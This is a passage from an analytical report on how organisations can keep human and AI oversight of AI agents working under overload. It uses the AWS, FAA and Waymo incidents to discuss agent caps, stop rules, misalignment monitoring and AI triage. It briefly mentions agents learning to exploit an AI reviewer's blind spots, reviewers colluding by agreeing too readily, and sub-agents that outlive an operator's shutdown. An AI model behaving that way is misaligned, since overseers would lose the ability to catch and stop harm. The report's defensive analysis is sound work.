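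EC2 depends on this database. Its management software holds a lease on each physical server and checks the server every few minutes to keep the lease active. These checks failed during the outage, and the leases gradually expired. EC2 can't start a new virtual machine on a server without a lease.

When the database came back, the software tried to renew the expired leases all at once. There were so many that the attempts timed out before they could finish, and the software then added new attempts to the queue. It was fully occupied but made no progress, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse", and there was no established procedure for recovering from it.

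| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | The database loses its address |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restore the address, and lease renewals start to pile up |
| 4:14 a.m. | After trying other remedies, engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting the lease software, which empties its queues |
| 5:28 a.m. | All servers have leases again, but a backlog of network settings has built up |
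| 10:36 a.m. | New virtual machines get their network settings at normal speed |
| 1:50 p.m. | EC2 is back to normal, with the limits on new requests removed |

A queue for human attention could collapse in much the same way as this queue of software tasks. Suppose a reviewer can judge 20 requests an hour, and agents withdraw each request after an hour's wait and submit a new one. Once more than 20 requests are waiting, a reviewer who takes them in order will spend all their time on requests that have already been withdrawn. Working harder helps only a little, so the company has to discard the old requests and let in fewer new ones.

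AWS now plans to automatically limit incoming work to the system that distributes network settings, based on the length of its queue. During the outage, its engineers chose to hold back background jobs in Lambda, a service that runs short programs for customers, so that requests needing an immediate answer could go first.

Air traffic control shows how an organisation can reduce its workload before anything visibly fails. A government shutdown left US controllers working without pay from 3 October 2025, and staff shortages increased. On 7 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to cut domestic flights at 40 busy airports by 4%, rising in steps to 10% a week later. The FAA's *Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations on the Use of Navigable Airspace* (2025) also let short-staffed facilities drop less essential services, such as radar help for small aircraft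 flying by sight and support for parachute flights.

The FAA dealt with the airlines' incentives as well as the controllers' workload. It could fine an airline up to $75,000 for each flight above its limit. Airlines normally risk losing take-off and landing slots they don't use, so the FAA agreed to treat the cancelled flights' slots as used. A company that limits its AI agents might need to make a similar promise that teams won't lose their budget for agents they pause.

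The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, said in its announcement that the agency was acting on "signs of stress in the system". These included safety reports and staffing triggers, which are alerts that a facility has too few controllers for normal service. Triggers peaked at 81 on 8 November and fell to 11 three days later (US Department of Transportation, 2025). The FAA then froze the flight cuts at 6%, lowered them to 3% on 15 November and ended them on 17 November (FAA, *Cancellation of Emergency Order*, 2025).

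Staffing triggers track something close to margin, so they can give an earlier warning than accidents or delays. But live counts can miss late reports. On 12 November, the department announced four triggers for that day, and two days later the FAA (2025) put that day's total at 13, so the first count was probably incomplete. Either number supports the decision to freeze the cuts, but a manager who uses live data to relax limits should allow for this delay in reporting.

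Mahomet Daily reports more than 10,100 cancellations between Friday 7 November and the following Wednesday, though some of those flights might have been cancelled even without the cuts. It is hard to tell how much safer the cuts made flying, because serious accidents are rare and staffing improved in the same week as the government reopened. The order came before an accident, but not early in the shortage, since controllers had stopped being paid five weeks before.

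For AI agents, the equivalent is a limit on how many can run at once. Suppose each agent sends a person one request every two hours and each request takes five minutes to judge. One reviewer can oversee 24 agents if they do nothing else, or 12 at 50% utilisation. Launching 30 agents would create a backlog even if none misbehaved. Reid and colleagues recommend caps on the number of sub-agents running at once, on their use of outside services and on how long each can run. The time limit also stops sub-agents that keep running after an operator has shut down the agent that launched them. Reid and colleagues report no test of how well these caps work.

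A cap limits ordinary demand better than correlated demand, because twelve agents that encounter the same broken task could all ask for help in the same minute. OpenAI's pause in training went further than a cap and gave staff time to deal with the cause.

Load shedding fails when the organisation drops the wrong work. The other real team in Google's chapter on overload, which ran storage systems, lost two-thirds of its members in 2016. The remaining engineers listed every task on a whiteboard, closed whatever they could and dropped anything they were unsure about. They cleared a backlog of several months in two days, and later found that almost none of the work they had dropped was worth resuming. Much of the backlog was duplicates and obsolete requests. A backlog of alerts about AI agents might also contain many of those, but one alert dropped by mistake could matter more than all the others.

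The Zürich team reduced this risk by silencing known alerts for a day, or a week at most, so that a real outage would not stay hidden for long. An attacker could still exploit the policy by making an attack look like the kind of work a team ignores. Filters on vulnerability reports have the same weakness.

### Stopping by default

OpenAI's rule is to pause an activity after 30 minutes of uncertainty about a severe alert. This limits how long an agent can keep causing harm while someone investigates, but only if the pause also happens when nobody responds to the alert.

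The cost depends on the number of alerts, which OpenAI has not published. For example, 1,000 severe alerts a day at 30 minutes each would take 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. Because alerts also arrive at weekends and a full-time employee works about 220 days a year, the company would need roughly 105 people who spent all their working time on alerts. If they spent a more realistic 80% of their time on alerts, it would need about 130. All of them would have to understand AI agents well enough to judge an ambiguous alert.

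Suppose the company can staff only 20 shifts, or 160 hours. That is enough time to answer 320 alerts, and the other 680 go unanswered. If 1% of alerts concern real incidents, about seven of the unanswered ones do. Under the rule, the company stops all seven, which would otherwise continue, but it also halts 673 harmless tasks.

The rule therefore halts work to prevent incidents that would otherwise be missed. This is usually worthwhile when an agent might be stealing credentials. But every team with a halted task knows it has lost time, while nobody can easily identify the seven incidents the rule prevented, because nobody has investigated the 680 alerts to find out which were real.

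Managers will therefore be under pressure to raise the threshold for a severe alert. If they raise it until only 320 alerts a day remain, the team can answer every one and the automatic halts disappear. But if the new threshold also excludes three of the ten real incidents, those three will continue without an alert or a halt. The company's records will look better even though it is missing incidents again. To check whether a higher threshold is safe, the company could investigate a random sample of the alerts that threshold excludes. Instead of raising the threshold, the team could try to answer all 1,000 alerts in the 160 hours it has, but that leaves less than ten minutes for each.

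A power cut on Saturday 20 December 2025 disabled traffic lights across San Francisco and left Waymo with a backlog of requests from its driverless taxis. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but requests for confirmation rose sharply. In some cases, the late replies added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert quoted in Fortune (2025), called the incident an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars.

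A stopped car can still be a hazard. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that hundreds of stalled taxis could block emergency vehicles after an earthquake or fire. Some of the taxis also blocked each other, so staff might have had to move them in a particular order. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that this is difficult if the remote assistance system treats each car as independent. Halted AI agents could also get in each other's way, for example if one stops while holding a file that others need.

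Waymo ended the backlog partly by shedding load, telling its cars to pull over and sending them back to depots in waves. It then announced a software update to let them cross dark junctions "more decisively" (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). The change may well be sensible, given how many junctions the cars had crossed. But we would also expect it from the staffing example, since Waymo responded to a surge of requests by making its cars less hesitant.

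Engineers may also switch off an automatic stop. During the AWS outage, health checks failed on servers that were working but had not yet received their network settings. The checks alternated between failing and passing, and an automatic safeguard took healthy capacity out of service. Engineers disabled the safeguard at 9:36 a.m. and turned it back on at 2:09 p.m. AWS is now adding a limit on how much capacity the safeguard can remove. A similar limit on stopping AI agents would prevent one faulty monitor from stopping all of a company's agents, but it would also leave some agents running if they all misbehaved at once.

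A stop rule also needs to cover every way agents can run. OpenAI now monitors some of its customers' agents for signs of misalignment. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that the company can stop a conversation automatically only if the customer uses a feature that lets OpenAI recognise the next request as part of the same conversation. Other requests through the same interface can trigger an alert to the customer but not an automatic stop. This monitoring doesn't cover an older interface. OpenAI warns that the monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate activity.

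Attackers could exploit the stop rule, because anyone who can set off severe alerts can halt the company's work. Frequent false halts would also strengthen the case for raising the threshold. The published accounts of stop rules for AI agents don't describe such an attack.

### AI-assisted incident response

AI could reduce the number of alerts that need a person and shorten the time spent on each alert. Anthropic uses Claude as the first responder when the system that builds and tests its software fails. According to Anthropic's *Claude on call*, Claude watches the on-call team's messages and related channels, keeps a memory of what happens there, and has its own access to the engineers' monitoring tools. A failed build is a favourable case for this approach because engineers can usually test a repair quickly and undo it if it is wrong.

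*AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey of 2,050 people in IT operations and engineering. Of these, 86% said AI had made them quicker at detecting problems, and 36% called the improvement significant. However, 14% said AI agents had made problems harder to detect and resolve, partly because checking whether the agents were right took time. The survey comes from *Splunk State of Observability*, a report by Cisco, which sells monitoring software under the Splunk brand. It measured opinions, and people can misjudge their own speed. J. Paul Reed, who manages incident response at the financial company Chime, cites an experiment with earlier AI tools in which developers took 19% longer with AI but believed they had been 20% faster.

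In *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, Reed also describes an experiment with nurses that measured performance directly. When the AI's predictions were most accurate, nurses did 53% to 67% better than they did without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. If every case were one of these two extremes and the percentages could be averaged, the AI would have to be right about 59% to 69% of the time for the nurses to break even. An oversight team would need a higher rate if one serious mistake outweighed the benefit of several quick successes.

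It is less clear whether explanations solve this. Reed says nurses did better when the AI gave an explanation without a recommendation. According to Woods's slides, which are apparently about the same research, AI explanations did not improve joint performance. Both could be true if explanations do less harm than recommendations but add little when people get both. Either way, giving responders the relevant evidence and letting them draw the conclusion seems safer than giving them only an answer.

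Over-reliance on AI can also slow recovery from a software incident. Reed describes a company that ran two versions of a service, one written in Java and the other in Go. The Go version mishandled some data, so responders asked an AI to translate the missing feature from Java. They used AI because nobody on the team knew Go well, but for the same reason they struggled to check the result. The new code came without tests and caused a second incident. Reed estimates that this made the original incident two or three times as long, but acknowledges there is no way to prove it.

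The AI also hid the team's lack of expertise. Reed thinks the person coordinating the response would have looked for a Go programmer if they had known the team was relying on AI. Without the AI, the responders would probably have had to ask for help. In Woods's terms, they had run out of margin, but their neighbours couldn't see it because work seemed to be continuing. Reed's main request is therefore that responders tell the coordinator when they use AI during an incident.

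Even accurate AI may save less work than the number of incidents it resolves would suggest. InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* describes this as the "leftover principle", in which automation takes the routine problems and leaves people with the unusual and difficult ones. Suppose a company has 100 incidents a day, of which 80 take ten minutes each and 20 take two hours each, for a total of about 53 hours of work. If AI resolves all 80 easy ones, people still have 40 hours of work, only 25% less than before. If each difficult incident then takes a third longer because the responder is out of practice or has to work out what the AI has already done, people are back to about 53 hours of work.

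The US government's standards agency has found no settled way to balance automated monitoring with monitoring that a person has checked. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The barriers they list include cost, a shortage of qualified staff and the difficulty of scaling up human monitoring during rapid rollouts. Participants also said it was unclear what an organisation should do once it detects an anomaly. The findings record what practitioners and researchers consider difficult, but don't measure how often monitoring fails or which balance works best.

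The greatest danger of relying on AI reviewers is a common-mode failure, in which a reviewer misses the same things as the agents it judges. Reid and colleagues warn that the reviewer may also agree with the agents too readily, and that agents can learn to exploit its blind spots if developers use its scores in training. Using a different company's model might reduce the overlap, but models trained on similar data could still share some errors.

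The tools people use to respond can also fail together with the system they are meant to repair. AWS engineers had to restore some of their internal tools before they could continue the recovery. AWS's customer support site moved to another region as planned, but a system that supplied account information returned invalid answers, and the site locked out legitimate customers. AWS had designed the site to bypass that system only if it failed to respond. A company could easily make the same mistake with AI triage by building a backup that starts only when the AI stops responding, which would not help if the AI kept dismissing real alerts.

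Staffing decisions can make such a failure worse. In the example above, a company might cut its staff to 50 hours a day, so that the 40 hours of difficult work keep them 80% busy. If the AI then fails, the team faces all 53 hours of work at once, which is more than it can handle. Reid and colleagues recommend leaving some decisions to people even when AI could make them, which maintains their skills and provides training data for AI systems. This uses some of the time the AI was supposed to save, but preserves some of the capacity the company would need if the AI failed.

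### Ratings for fast, numerous and adversarial failures

The ratings below are judgements based on the cases in this and earlier sections. A fast failure does its damage before a person can normally finish investigating. In an adversarial failure, a person or an AI agent deliberately bypasses or exploits the safeguards.

| Design | Fast failures | Numerous failures | Adversarial failures |
|---|---|---|---|
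| Held reserve | Weak. A free engineer still needs time to investigate | Good if demand grows slowly, though the evidence is only Google's account of its own teams | No evidence |
| Mutual aid | Weak unless the helpers already know the system. Evernote reports quicker recovery but gives no figures | Good if the helpers aren't overloaded too. One Google team is the main example | No evidence |
| Load shedding, including caps on agents | Partial. AWS engineers took almost two hours to start limiting work, and an automatic limit should be faster | Strong for clearing a backlog, as at AWS. No evidence on caps for AI agents | No evidence from a deliberate attack. Attackers could imitate the work a team drops |
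| Stopping by default | Strong in principle, with some support from market halts. No published results for AI agents | Poor if many alerts are false, because work stops and pressure to raise the threshold grows. Waymo's backlog is a partial example | No evidence. Attackers could set off halts deliberately |
| AI that sorts alerts or investigates | Mixed. Staff report faster detection, but wrong advice can slow recovery | Good for searching large records. Less helpful if the difficult incidents take most of the time | Mixed. Hugging Face's AI detected the intrusion but underrated it. No evidence on attacks aimed at the AI's blind spots |
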